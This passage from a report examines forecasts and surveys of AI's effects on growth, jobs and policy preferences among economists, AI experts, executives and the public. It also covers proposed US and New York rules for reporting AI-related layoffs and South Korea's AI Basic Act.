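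The economists expected very little of this to show up as unemployment. Their median forecast for the 2050 unemployment rate was 5 percent overall and 6 percent if AI progress is rapid, against 8 percent for the AI specialists in the rapid case. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had suggested 10 to 20 percent within five years. Official unemployment includes only people who are looking for work, so those who give up or retire early aren't counted. AI could also hurt workers who keep their jobs. José Scheinkman, an economist at Columbia University, told the Kent Clark Center, which polls prominent economists, that countries with rigid wages would have more unemployment while others would have stagnant pay. Karger's economists thought workers' share of national output would fall from 55.5 percent to 45 percent by 2050 if progress is rapid.

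Economists who expected great technical progress still forecast ordinary growth, and their written explanations mostly cite delay. Electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity because firms had to rebuild their operations around them. Several economists expected an ageing population, trade wars and lower immigration to cancel out part of the gain, and others pointed to shortages of energy, chips and data centres. The economists' forecast of 2.5 percent was still higher than eight of nine comparable forecasts from governments, banks and international bodies. Annual growth of 3.5 percent instead of 2.5 would make the US economy about a quarter larger by 2050.

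Nearly a quarter of the economists forecast growth of at least 5 percent by 2030 if progress is rapid, and this group was gloomier about jobs. Their median forecast for labour force participation in 2050 was 46.6 percent, compared with 58 percent among the rest. They probably expected higher growth and lower participation because both would follow from AI replacing human labour on a large scale.

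### What the forecasters disagree about

Two people can disagree about growth because they expect different technology or because they expect the same technology to have different effects. Suppose one forecaster gives rapid progress a 40 percent chance and expects growth of 8 percent with it and 2 percent without it, for an overall forecast of 4.4 percent. Another gives rapid progress a 10 percent chance and expects growth of 6 percent with it and 2.4 percent without it, for an overall forecast of about 2.8 percent. If the second forecaster adopted the first one's odds but kept their own growth figures, their forecast would rise to about 3.8 percent. That would close about two thirds of the gap, so the two disagree mainly about technology.

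Karger and colleagues used variance decomposition to work out which kind of disagreement was more common among economists. Variance measures how spread out a set of forecasts is. The researchers combined every economist's range of possible outcomes into one distribution and divided its variance into four parts.

| Source of the spread in economists' forecasts | Growth to 2030 (%) | Participation in 2050 (%) |
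|---|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about the outcome within a scenario | 78.7 | 56.7 |
| Disagreement between economists about the outcome within a scenario | 16.1 | 39.7 |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9 | 3.5 |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Most of the spread in economists' forecasts comes from each economist's own uncertainty. Where economists disagree with each other, it is almost entirely about what a given level of AI would do to the economy, rather than how good AI will become. Tom Cunningham concluded the opposite in a 2025 review of growth forecasts. For labor force participation in 2050, disagreement about effects was even larger among AI specialists, at 62 percent of the total spread.

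The method may understate disagreement about technology. It merges the slow and moderate scenarios, and two people who both say "rapid" may imagine different AI capabilities, so that a disagreement about capability looks like one about economics. Karger and colleagues accept this but think the effect is small, because most written explanations showed similar interpretations of the scenarios. People who expect AI far beyond the rapid scenario may also have had no scenario that matched their view.

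### A panel that repeats the questions

Asking similar questions again after AI has advanced gives better evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a monthly survey, planned to last three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) introduced it with 339 experts from industry, universities and policy organisations. The median expert expected AI to assist with 18 percent of US work hours by 2030. Karger's economists expected 10.1 percent, up from an estimated 3.35 percent in 2024, or 24.2 percent if progress was rapid. The panel's overall forecast was therefore closer to the economists' forecast for rapid progress than to their overall one. Only some of the panel's members are economists, and the gap fits the economists' general belief that firms adopt new technology slowly.

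In February 2026 the panel answered a shorter version of Karger's questionnaire. Its economists gave rapid AI progress a median probability of 20 percent, twice the figure in Karger's sample. The median forecast for overall growth to 2030 was 2.5 percent in both samples. For growth after rapid progress, it was 3.0 percent in the panel and 3.3 percent in Karger's sample. The samples contained different people, so the higher probability may not reflect a change of mind. But the result supports the variance decomposition, since economists who thought rapid progress much more likely still forecast similar growth.

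*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, an online forum post about the panel (known as LEAP), objects that even the slow scenario depends on contested assumptions about household robots. Respondents who expected less progress than that had no option to choose. The Institute also revised *Introducing LEAP*, its report on the first results, after critics found a mistake in how it had framed a question about what the panel itself would later judge. Such questions are easy to misread. A forecaster who expects one expert in five to choose "rapid" in 2030 has not given rapid progress a one-in-five chance, because the forecaster may be certain that most of the panel will choose another scenario.

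Later surveys suggest that experts are raising their expectations faster than the public is. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), people who had answered in mid-2025 again rated how much AI would matter by 2040, on a scale up to 10 where credit cards are 7 and electricity is 8. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's rose only from 7.18 to 7.25. AI may be progressing faster than any of these groups expects. In April and May 2026 the median expert expected that by the end of the year AI would complete, with 80 percent reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. By 8 May the research organisation METR had already measured 3.1 hours for a model from Anthropic.

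The pace of AI progress made much more difference to forecasts of disaster than to forecasts of growth. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a survey from May and June, the median expert gave a 1 percent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 if progress is slow, and a 5 percent chance if it is rapid. So an economist and a safety researcher could agree that AI will improve rapidly, but the economist might see little reason to change policy while the safety researcher saw a fivefold increase in the risk of catastrophe.

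### What each group wanted government to do

Karger and colleagues described six policies, including the cost and funding of each, and asked whether the United States should adopt each one with at most minor changes. Retraining support would pay up to $25,000 a year for two years to workers displaced from industries at high risk of automation. A universal basic income would give every adult $1,000 a month, funded by a 15 percent value-added tax. A job guarantee would offer any adult a federally funded job with benefits at $15 an hour or more, funded by a 0.5 percent value-added tax. A compute tax would charge those who use large amounts of electricity for AI and send the money to consumers. A "Manhattan Project" would spend about $120 billion a year to speed up AI development.

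| Policy | Economists (%) | AI specialists (%) | Superforecasters (%) | Public (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining support | 71.8 | 69.2 | 76.3 | 78.5 |
| Higher unemployment insurance | 62.3 | 55.8 | 63.2 | 64.0 |
| Universal basic income | 37.4 | 34.6 | 39.5 | 47.9 |
| Job guarantee | 13.7 | 34.6 | 28.9 | 57.1 |
| Compute tax | 30.5 | 42.3 | 44.7 | 55.2 |
| "Manhattan Project" for AI | 55.8 | 34.6 | 21.1 | 44.6 |

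Economists and the public both wanted retraining and better unemployment insurance. They differed most on a job guarantee, by 43 points, and a compute tax, by 25. The gap on basic income, about 10 points, is smaller than it looks in press summaries. With 69 economists and 401 citizens, its margin of error would be about 12 points even if both samples had been random.

The elites also disagreed with one another. Economists were the most supportive of government spending to speed up AI. AI specialists were much less enthusiastic, even though some of their employers might receive the money. They were also more than twice as likely as economists to back a job guarantee, although most did not.

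Different expectations about the job guarantee do not explain the gap in support. The economists thought it would raise labor force participation in 2030 more than any other policy on the list, by one percentage point, or by two if AI progress was rapid. The public expected two points in both cases. Both groups forecast almost no effect on growth. In their written answers, the economists objected that government would create unproductive jobs and draw workers away from better ones. The public may have cared more about giving people work than about what they would produce. Support might also have been lower if the question had named a larger tax, because half a percent sounds cheap for a job with benefits for anyone who wants one.

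Some members of the public may simply agree to proposals more readily than economists do. Average support across the six policies was 58 percent among the public and 45 percent among economists. But the gap on the job guarantee was much larger than this 13-point difference, and economists were more likely than the public to support the "Manhattan Project."

### Why the pattern is the reverse of Pew's

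In Pew's surveys, experts and the public had very different expectations but similar preferences on regulation. Here their expectations were similar, but their preferences differed widely on two of the six policies. The samples, questions and subject also differed from Pew's.

The expectations may look similar partly because of how Karger and colleagues asked for them. Each forecasting question came with background information and a chart of past values, and someone unsure about labour force participation could reasonably extend the line on the chart. The researchers suspect that people relied on the charts too much. Pew did not ask for figures in its questions about jobs, so its respondents had no line to extend. Karger and colleagues also discarded forecasts that contradicted themselves, such as an overall growth figure outside the range of the person's three scenarios. That left 261 of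 the 401 members of the public in the main comparison of growth forecasts, but 64 of the 69 economists. The public in that comparison is therefore unusually good with numbers.

The monthly panel and Pew asked almost the same question about AI's effect on the country over 20 years, so comparing them gives some idea of how much the choice of respondents matters. The experts' answers were nearly identical, with 57.5 percent of the panel's experts and 56 percent of Pew's expecting a good effect. Among the public, 42 percent of the panel's respondents and 17 percent of Pew's expected one. The surveys were almost two years apart, but other polls show no sign of a 25-point improvement in American opinion. The more likely explanation for the gap is that people who regularly fill in forecasting surveys are much friendlier to AI than the average adult. Pew's probability sample is the better guide to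 the population as a whole.

A precise definition can change which group is more worried. Pew found that the public was more likely than experts to expect AI to cause "major harm to humans". The panel defined a major harm event as one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave this a 62 percent chance by 2050, and the median member of the public gave it 35 percent. Experts may think of power grid failures and cyberattacks, the most common answers when the panel explained its forecasts. A threshold as low as 50 deaths would not make harm easier to imagine for people who picture only a robot uprising.

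The difference in preferences seems to come mostly from what the surveys asked about. Pew's question on regulation named no specific rule, while Karger and colleagues asked about programmes that would cost money, several of which raise old arguments about work, taxes and the size of the state. Economists had firm views on job guarantees long before the current debate about AI. Compulsory safety tests do not divide economists and voters along those lines, so the 43-point gap is a poor guide to opinion on safety-oriented AI policy. It is more relevant to what will happen if AI eliminates millions of jobs, because voters may then most want help that economists advise against.

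## What executives and employees expect, and the bills on AI job losses

By early 2026 most executives, who decide whom their firms hire and dismiss, said AI had not yet changed the size of their workforce. On average they expected modest cuts over the next three years, while some AI company leaders were predicting losses several times larger. American lawmakers responded with proposals to make employers report AI-related layoffs, but after a year of New York's version, no employer had reported any.

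### What executives and employees expect at their own firms

The broadest evidence comes from *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), which draws on surveys that put the same questions to nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Central banks ran the American, British and German surveys, and Macquarie University ran the Australian one. The American and British teams recruited executives by telephone, confirmed their positions and did not pay them, because paid online surveys of executives can attract many impostors. In the past, firms in these panels that forecast ten percentage points more employment growth than others went on to have nearly five points more, on average, over the next year. Nobody has a comparable record of forecasting the effects of AI.

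More than 90 percent of the executives said AI had not affected the number of people they employed over the past three years, although 69 percent of the firms used it. For the next three years, 63 percent expected no effect, 18 percent expected a cut of less than 5 percent and 8 percent expected a larger cut. The remaining 11 percent or so expected to employ more people. To get an average, the researchers counted each small change as 2.5 percent and each large one as 7.5 percent:

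Expected cuts: 0.18 × 2.5 + 0.08 × 7.5 = 0.45 + 0.60 = 1.05 percent.

The firms that expected to grow offset about a third of the expected cuts, leaving an average fall of 0.7 percent. More than half of the expected cuts come from the 8 percent of firms that chose "large", which said only that the cut would exceed 5 percent. If their cuts averaged 15 percent instead of the assumed 7.5, the overall fall would be about 1.3 percent.

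British executives expected a fall of 1.4 percent and Americans 1.2 percent, but Germans and Australians expected much less. Yotzov and colleagues convert the average fall of 0.7 percent into 1.75 million fewer jobs across the four countries by 2028. But their average weights countries by number of replies, and about 2,500 German firms replied compared with about 1,000 American ones. The American forecast alone, applied to the roughly 160 million Americans in work, gives a loss of about 1.9 million jobs. Neither figure includes jobs at firms that do not exist yet.

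British executives became more pessimistic during 2025. In the spring they had expected employment to fall by 0.8 percent. They also expected about two thirds of the reduction to come from hiring fewer people and the rest from more people leaving.

In December 2025 the researchers asked about 3,000 American employees the same questions about their own employers. They expected AI to increase their employers' workforces by an average of 0.5 percent over three years. They were less hopeful than executives about productivity.

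This gap is the reverse of the one Pew found, where the public was much more likely than AI experts to expect fewer jobs. Pew asked about the whole country, and people can believe that AI will destroy jobs nationally but still think their own company is safe. Employees also know less than executives about hiring plans, and they see few warning signs when a firm shrinks by leaving posts empty. If many workers expect other people, not themselves, to lose their jobs, fear of AI could be widespread in polls but have little effect on how people vote.

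### Why the headline figures vary so much

Other surveys of executives have produced far more alarming headlines. The World Economic Forum's *Future of Jobs Report* (2025), the latest edition of a survey of large employers, covers more than 1,000 companies with over 14 million workers. McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts* draws on the consulting firm's annual survey of organisations. Madhyamam's *99% of CEOs expect AI to cause job cuts within two years* reports a 2026 survey of 825 top executives by Mercer, another consulting firm. Just Capital, a non-profit that studies corporate behaviour, polled 105 executives, 102 institutional investors and 1,000 US adults in April 2026 for its *Mid-Year 2026 American Public, Investor, and Corporate Leader Perspectives* (2026).

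| Survey | What executives or employers expected | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Yotzov and colleagues | AI will reduce their firm's total workforce within three years | 26 |
| Just Capital | AI will cause large-scale job losses within two to three years | 22 |
| McKinsey | AI will reduce their organisation's headcount within a year | 39 |
| World Economic Forum | They will shrink their workforce by 2030 as AI automates tasks | 41 |
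| Mercer | AI will cause at least some job losses within two years | 99 |

Much of the variation comes from differences in what the surveys asked. A company that dismisses 50 clerks and hires 50 engineers has had "at least some job losses", so its chief executive could agree with Mercer's statement and still tell Yotzov and colleagues that total employment would not change. Alongside any cuts, 77 percent of the Forum's employers intended to retrain existing staff and 70 percent to hire AI specialists, according to KSL's *41% of companies worldwide plan to reduce workforces by 2030*. The Forum's employers were also large companies, and Yotzov and colleagues found that larger firms in Britain expected bigger cuts.

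McKinsey's survey is unusual because an earlier forecast can be compared with the outcome. In 2025, 32 percent of respondents expected AI to reduce headcount, but a year later only 14 percent reported a reduction. Now 39 percent expect cuts, and if the same proportion of these forecasts came true, about 17 percent would report them. This is only a rough guide, since the respondents may have changed between the two years, but the comparison suggests that executives expect AI to change their firms sooner than it does.

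The Richmond Fed's *How Might AI Change the Workplace?* (2026), based on 603 replies from US financial executives in late 2025, similarly found little evidence that AI had reduced employment or soon would. Larger companies, however, expected to shift from routine clerical work to technical jobs. In *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026), a survey of managers, the most common answer was that AI would have no effect on hiring over the next two years, for both beginners and experienced staff. Managers were more likely to expect reduced hiring of beginners than of experienced staff, especially at large firms.

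### Investors, the public and who should pay

Just Capital's figures show that headlines can easily exaggerate the gap between executives and the public. Thirty percent of the public expected large-scale job losses, compared with 22 percent of executives and 20 percent of investors. But 52 percent of executives and 60 percent of investors expected fewer entry-level positions, compared with only 29 percent of the public. Adding the two answers together, 74 percent of executives and 59 percent of the public expected some reduction in jobs, though most of those executives expected it to fall on young applicants.

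The report also says that the share of executives expecting large-scale losses "jumped 70%" between two waves of the survey, from 13 to 22 percent. Each wave sampled about 100 executives, and even if Just Capital had drawn them at random, a difference of up to ten points could be due to chance. The share of investors expecting such losses doubled from 10 to 20 percent, so expectations may really have worsened, but the size of the change is uncertain.

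The groups disagreed more about what companies owe to people who lose their jobs. Fifty-eight percent of the public and 43 percent of investors thought companies should set aside more than 5 percent of their AI spending for displaced workers, compared with 17 percent of executives. Sixty-four percent of the public expected advance notice of workforce changes caused by AI, but only 27 percent of executives said their companies gave notice of layoffs. Investors were closer to the public than to executives on both points, although their returns depend on the savings. Just Capital's researchers think few companies have built support programmes because few have made large cuts, and 19 percent of the executives reported significant job cuts so far.

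### How far the AI company leaders depart from this

In May 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, forecast 10 to 20 percent unemployment within five years and said AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs. He repeated the unemployment forecast on *60 Minutes* later that year, according to Print & Promo Marketing's *Bipartisan Bill Seeks Transparency on AI-Driven Job Losses*.

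About 167 million Americans are in the labour force, so if unemployment rose from 4 percent to 10 percent, the low end of Amodei's forecast, about 10 million more people would be out of work. At 20 percent, the high end, the increase would be about 27 million. American executives' forecasts imply about 1.9 million fewer jobs, which would raise unemployment by 1.1 percentage points even if everyone affected stayed unemployed. Amodei's forecast is therefore at least five times as large as theirs, and up to 14 times as large at the high end.

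Surveys of executives cannot settle who is right. Executives know their own budgets and hiring plans, but those in the four-country survey used AI for only about an hour and a half a week on average. AI company leaders see unreleased models, but they do not know how quickly an insurer or a hotel chain can reorganise its work. They also sell AI, which investors value partly because it may replace labour. But forecasts of mass unemployment invite regulation, so they do not simply serve their companies' interests.

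The two sides are closer on who will be affected. Amodei singled out entry-level office workers, and most of the executives Just Capital surveyed expected fewer entry-level jobs. Amodei's view on the number of jobs was closer to the public's fears than to what most executives or economists expected.

Some technology executives have acted on similar beliefs. Fortune (2026) reports that the payments company Block cut about 40 percent of its workforce, more than 4,000 people, because of AI, and that the software company Atlassian cut 10 percent. Such cases get far more press coverage than the thousands of firms that report no change.

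### What the employment data showed by late 2026

US unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, well below the range Amodei had forecast 18 months earlier. The forecast runs to 2030, so it could still come true. But hiring had almost stopped. Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when economists had expected them to add 90,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026).

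*US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that unemployment fell partly because people left the labour force, which shrank by 178,000 in November and by a million over the year. Economists disagreed about what this meant. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics thought the economy was close to full employment and had run out of workers to hire. Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union thought it was stuck with little hiring and little firing. Andrew Husby of BNP Paribas thought rising productivity was replacing job growth. Husby's explanation is the most compatible with AI having an effect, but a monthly total cannot show whether AI, an ageing population or something else is responsible.

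Employers cite AI more directly when they explain their layoffs. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, tracks announced layoffs and the reasons companies give. Blumenfeld's *Challenger Report* (2026) counts 692,510 announced cuts from January to November 2026, down 41 percent from the same months of 2025, although cuts in technology rose 16 percent. 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese financial news report on the same data, says employers attributed 142,393 of the cuts to AI, which is 21 percent of the total and 2.6 times the 2025 figure. Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) reports that the share reached 28 percent in November, when consumer goods makers and insurers had joined technology companies in citing AI.

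These are announcements, and a company may prefer to blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway because sales were poor. Even taken at face value, they amount to about 13,000 jobs a month. Goldman Sachs estimated that AI was eliminating about 16,000 US jobs a month, according to Just Capital. At that rate AI would eliminate about 190,000 jobs a year, or 0.12 percent of employment, which is too small to show up clearly in the national unemployment rate.

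The clearest sign of an effect is among young workers. The economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used payroll records to track employment in jobs that AI could do, such as software development and customer service. According to a summary by SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford University, employment in these jobs has fallen since late 2022 among people at the start of their careers but held steady or grown among older workers. Yotzov and colleagues put the relative fall at 16 percent for workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs.

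AI may not be the cause of the fall in entry-level employment. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a study by Lambert and Schindler, who used job postings and new hires in four countries and found that remote work explained the fall better than AI did. The two effects are hard to separate because the jobs people can do from home are largely the ones AI can do (the correlation is 0.7). A Danish study cited by Yotzov and colleagues found that chatbots had almost no effect on earnings or employment as of 2024.

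National studies have found little disruption so far. Brookings, working with Yale University's Budget Lab, found that the mix of occupations in the US economy was broadly stable in the 33 months after the release of ChatGPT. A 2026 update again found only a modest effect, according to Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds*. Young workers could still face a serious problem. If workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs made up 1 percent of employment, a 16 percent fall in their number would remove only 0.16 percent of all jobs, which a study of the national mix could easily miss.

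### The Hawley-Warner bill

U.S. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025) on 5 November 2025. It would require publicly traded companies, some private companies and federal agencies to report every quarter to the Department of Labor on how AI is affecting their staff. The reports would cover new hires as well as layoffs, according to Axios' *Hawley and Warner introduce AI jobs bill* (2025), and the department would publish the results. The bill would not restrict layoffs or pay anyone who lost a job.

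The Senate referred the Hawley-Warner bill to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. It had not become law by 3 August 2026, when the law firm Steptoe (2026) updated its list of federal AI legislation. The only enacted law on the list was the TAKE IT DOWN Act, on intimate images published without consent. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse and the senators will have to reintroduce it.

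Forecasts seem to have prompted Warner and Hawley's bill to track AI job losses more than measured losses did. Hawley's press release said that AI could drive unemployment up by as much as 20 percent in five years, according to ESG Dive. Announced layoffs attributed to AI came to about 55,000 in the first 11 months of 2025. Warner presented the bill as a way to find out what was happening, saying in *Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track Number of Jobs Lost* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2025) that "good policy starts with good data."

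The bill only partly addresses public worry. Most people in Just Capital's poll wanted notice and money for displaced workers, and most of the public in Karger's survey supported a federal job guarantee. A reporting duty provides none of these. Lawmakers can support it even if they disagree about the facts, because a senator who believes Amodei and one who believes the Richmond Fed's finance chiefs would both learn something from the reports. The bill did not pass, but most bills never leave committee, so its failure to advance does not show that business blocked it.

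The bill was one of six introduced in Congress between March 2025 and March 2026 to assess or address AI's effects on work, according to *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts*, a brief from the AI policy research organisation GovAI. The others include the Workforce of the Future Act and the AI Workforce PREPARE Act. None of the six is among the enacted laws on Steptoe's August list.

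### New York's question about layoffs

New York moved faster because it could add a question to an existing form. State law requires larger employers to give notice of mass layoffs. In January 2025 Governor Kathy Hochul announced that the state's labour department would ask whether AI had contributed to the layoffs, as Clark and Foreman explain in *Governor Hochul Seeks to Expand New York WARN Notice Requirements*. The department added the question in March 2025. Employers tick a box if "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs, and must then name the technology.

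After about a year, more than 160 companies had filed notices in New York and none had blamed AI or automation, according to the National Law Review. Over the same period, companies across the country publicly attributed tens of thousands of job cuts to AI. One explanation is that AI had little to do with layoffs in New York. Another is that telling investors AI has replaced workers can make a company look efficient, while telling a labour department may attract scrutiny or complaints from former staff. Employers also decide for themselves whether AI "contributed", and a company reorganising for several reasons can easily leave the box empty.

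In January 2026, state senator Jeremy Cooney introduced the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the labor law* (2026), which would create a statutory duty to disclose AI or automation as a factor in workforce reductions. The Senate sent it to its Committee on Labor. The requirement might make employers consider more seriously whether AI or automation contributed to job cuts, but they would still make that judgment themselves.

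New York's question has a larger gap, because it covers only layoffs. British executives expected most of the reduction to come from hiring fewer people, and the young workers in the payroll studies may never have been hired. Layoff notices would miss both. The federal bill would do better by asking about hiring, though it too would rely on employers to say what AI had caused. Payroll records broken down by age and occupation don't depend on employers' explanations, and they have already shown the fall in young workers' employment. Legislators might learn more from regular access to these records than from either reporting rule.

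## Public trust and AI law in Asia and Australia

Most of the surveys so far come from the United States, one of the countries most worried about AI. South Koreans are among the least worried, but South Korea has a comprehensive AI law in force and the United States does not. Australians are about as worried as Americans, and their government proposed compulsory rules in 2024 but later dropped them.

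### What the largest surveys found

Pew polled 25 countries in the first half of 2025 for *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025). It surveyed people by phone in Japan and South Korea, in person at home in India and Indonesia, and through a probability panel in Australia. Across the 25 countries, a median of 34 percent of adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, 16 percent were more excited than concerned, and 42 percent felt both equally. South Korea had the smallest concerned share, at 16 percent, but only 22 percent of South Koreans were more excited than concerned, and 61 percent felt both equally.

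The polling company Ipsos (2025) questioned 23,216 adults online in 30 countries that spring. Stanford HAI uses the same survey in the AI Index, where 59 percent of respondents say AI products have more benefits than drawbacks and 52 percent say the products make them nervous. Ipsos's own averages are 56 and 53 percent. Stanford HAI added Chinese data that Ipsos did not publish, but one extra country cannot account for the first difference. Even if every Chinese respondent had agreed, the average would have been:

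(30 × 56 + 100) / 31 = 57.4 percent.

The rise in optimism that Stanford HAI reports, from 55 percent in 2024 to 59 percent in 2025, may therefore be smaller than it looks.

Ipsos also asked whether people trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly. On average, 54 percent did, and the figures ranged from 31 percent in the United States to 81 percent in Singapore. A chart description on Stanford HAI's website mistakenly gives 91 percent for Singapore, but the chapter itself and Ipsos's table both have 81.

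The third and largest survey, by researchers at the University of Melbourne working with the accounting firm KPMG, covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) report in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* that 70 percent thought AI needed regulation and 43 percent thought existing safeguards were adequate. Yet 83 percent did not know of any law or policy on AI in their own country.

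| Share of adults (%) | Singapore | South Korea | Australia | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI products make them nervous (Ipsos) | 58 | 40 | 67 | 29 | 64 |
| AI products make them excited (Ipsos) | 67 | 69 | 40 | 46 | 38 |
| More concerned than excited (Poushter and colleagues) | not asked | 16 | 49 | 28 | 50 |
| Trust own government to regulate AI responsibly (Ipsos) | 81 | 46 | 46 | 32 | 31 |
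| Trust own country to regulate AI effectively (Poushter and colleagues) | not asked | 55 | 65 | 41 | 44 |
| Current safeguards are adequate (Gillespie and colleagues) | 52 | 37 | 30 | 23 | 29 |

A newer survey by Ipsos and Google asked whether it mattered more to advance science, medicine and other fields through AI or to protect affected industries through regulation. Stanford HAI reports that 58 percent worldwide chose advances and 41 percent chose protection. South Koreans (70 percent) and Japanese (67 percent) were among the most likely to choose advances, while Singaporeans (53 percent) and Australians (52 percent) were almost evenly split. The question was about protecting industries, so someone who wanted strict safety tests for chatbots might still have chosen advances.

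### How far the figures can be compared

The bias in online samples can be large. In Greece, Poushter and colleagues found that 52 percent of less frequent internet users were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 20 percent of those online almost constantly. If a country had those two rates and 60 percent of its adults were online almost constantly, the true share of adults who were more concerned than excited would be 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 52 = 32.8 percent. A survey that reached only the people online almost constantly would give 20 percent.

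The problem is worst in poorer countries, where online samples are mostly urban and educated. Stanford HAI gives Nigeria as an example from the Melbourne study. *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), from the same study, responds that people in emerging economies remain more positive about AI even after controls for age and education. These controls help, but neither they nor weighting can correct for what makes people volunteer for surveys.

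People in different countries also use answer scales differently. Some tend to agree with whatever statement they read, while others avoid strong answers, and survey researchers often cite Japan as an example of the second habit. Of the 25 countries Pew polled, Japan had the largest share who had heard a lot about AI (53 percent). But of the 30 that Ipsos polled, it had the smallest shares who said they understood AI well (41 percent), who felt nervous about it, and who wanted companies to disclose their use of it. A reluctance to agree would explain all three Ipsos results.

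Comparing two answers from the same country partly corrects for a general reluctance to agree with survey statements, which should lower both. Subtracting the nervous share from the excited share gives Japan +17, South Korea +29, Singapore +9, Australia −27 and the United States −26. On this measure Japan is fairly positive about AI, although Ipsos describes it as neither excited nor nervous.

The wording of the questions also affects the results. In the four countries in the table that both companies polled, trust was 9 to 19 points higher in Pew's survey than in Ipsos's. Pew counted people who had "some" trust, which is a lower bar than agreeing that a government will act responsibly. Australia and South Korea are level in the Ipsos survey, but Australia is ten points ahead in Pew's. The table has no Pew figure to compare with Singapore's 81 percent. An unknown number of Singaporeans and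 Chinese may also hesitate to criticise their government to a pollster.

### South Korea

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, and the act took effect on 22 January 2026. Seoulz's *Korea Leads Global AI Governance With Landmark Basic Act* (2026) reports that 260 of the assembly's 300 members voted for it. According to Yoo's *South Korea becomes second after EU to fully implement comprehensive AI law* (2026), only the European Union had adopted a comparable law before.

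In *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, the lawyer Andrew Eichen divides the act into three tracks: transparency duties for generative and "high-impact" AI, safety requirements for frontier models, and wider governance duties. High-impact uses include health care and nuclear safety, where a human must oversee the system. The safety requirements apply to models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, whose developers must assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life. The safety track fits the definition of safety-oriented AI policy most closely. The law firm Cooley notes in its guide, *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), that the act also applies to companies outside the country.

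Public alarm does not seem to have led to South Korea's AI act. When Pew surveyed South Koreans just after the vote, few were mainly concerned about AI. Only 21 percent had heard a lot about it, and only 6 percent of people aged 50 and over had. The act took effect a year after the survey, so its enforcement cannot explain the low level of concern.

South Korean officials and legislators had other reasons for the AI Basic Act. The government wants the country to be among the world's top three AI powers, according to Ynetnews' *South Korea launches landmark laws to regulate AI* (2026). The US International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* describes the law as both promoting the industry and setting baseline duties. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* also connects the law to a specific harm, the use of AI to make sexual images, mostly of underage girls. The public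 may therefore have wanted action against this use of AI even though it was relaxed about AI in general.

Start-ups complained that the wording of South Korea's AI Basic Act was vague and that compliance would hold them back. The government responded with a support desk for companies and a grace period of at least a year, during which it will not carry out fact-finding investigations or impose fines. The largest fine is only 30 million won, or about $20,000. Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, thinks a first year of guidance rather than punishment could be a model for other countries (심, 2026, *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"*).

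By late 2026 the complaints were more about clarity than strictness. Industry still wanted a better test for what counts as high-impact AI, according to 이데일리's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026), an assessment of the act's first six months. 김 (2026), in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*, reports that Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at Bae, Kim & Lee, criticised the act for leaving unclear who must do what and for giving victims too little help when an AI system that acts on its own causes an accident.

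Between 22 June and 3 August 2026, legislators introduced nine bills to amend the act (안 2026, *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*). Kim Sung-won, a conservative, wants the state to designate and manage models that threaten national security. Kim Hyun, of the Democratic Party, wants companies to limit in advance what their AI agents may do. Another Democrat's bill would exempt simple photo editing from the labelling rules, and a Progressive Party member's bill would treat AI that assigns or manages workers as high-impact. Members of both main parties have proposed stricter safety rules, and none of the bills described would repeal the act.

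The amendments that have passed are milder. One, in force since July, requires public bodies to consider AI products first when buying and supports people who have trouble using AI. Another requires state-funded projects to share their training data, according to 이 (2026), in *과기부, AI기본법 개정안 통과…데이터 연계·개방 의무화*. On 6 November the national AI strategy committee decided that ministries should amend the Basic Act and other existing laws before writing new ones, with a separate law for defence, according to 김 (2026), in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*. The aims are to avoid overlapping laws and make the rules more predictable for companies, according to 서울신문's *AI 입법 중복 막는다…정부, 기본법 중심 정비* (2026).

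That decision makes the Basic Act harder to repeal, because later rules will depend on it. Enforcement of the Act is less certain. The government promised a grace period of "at least" a year, so the period cannot end before January 2027, and officials could extend it without asking the Assembly.

### Japan

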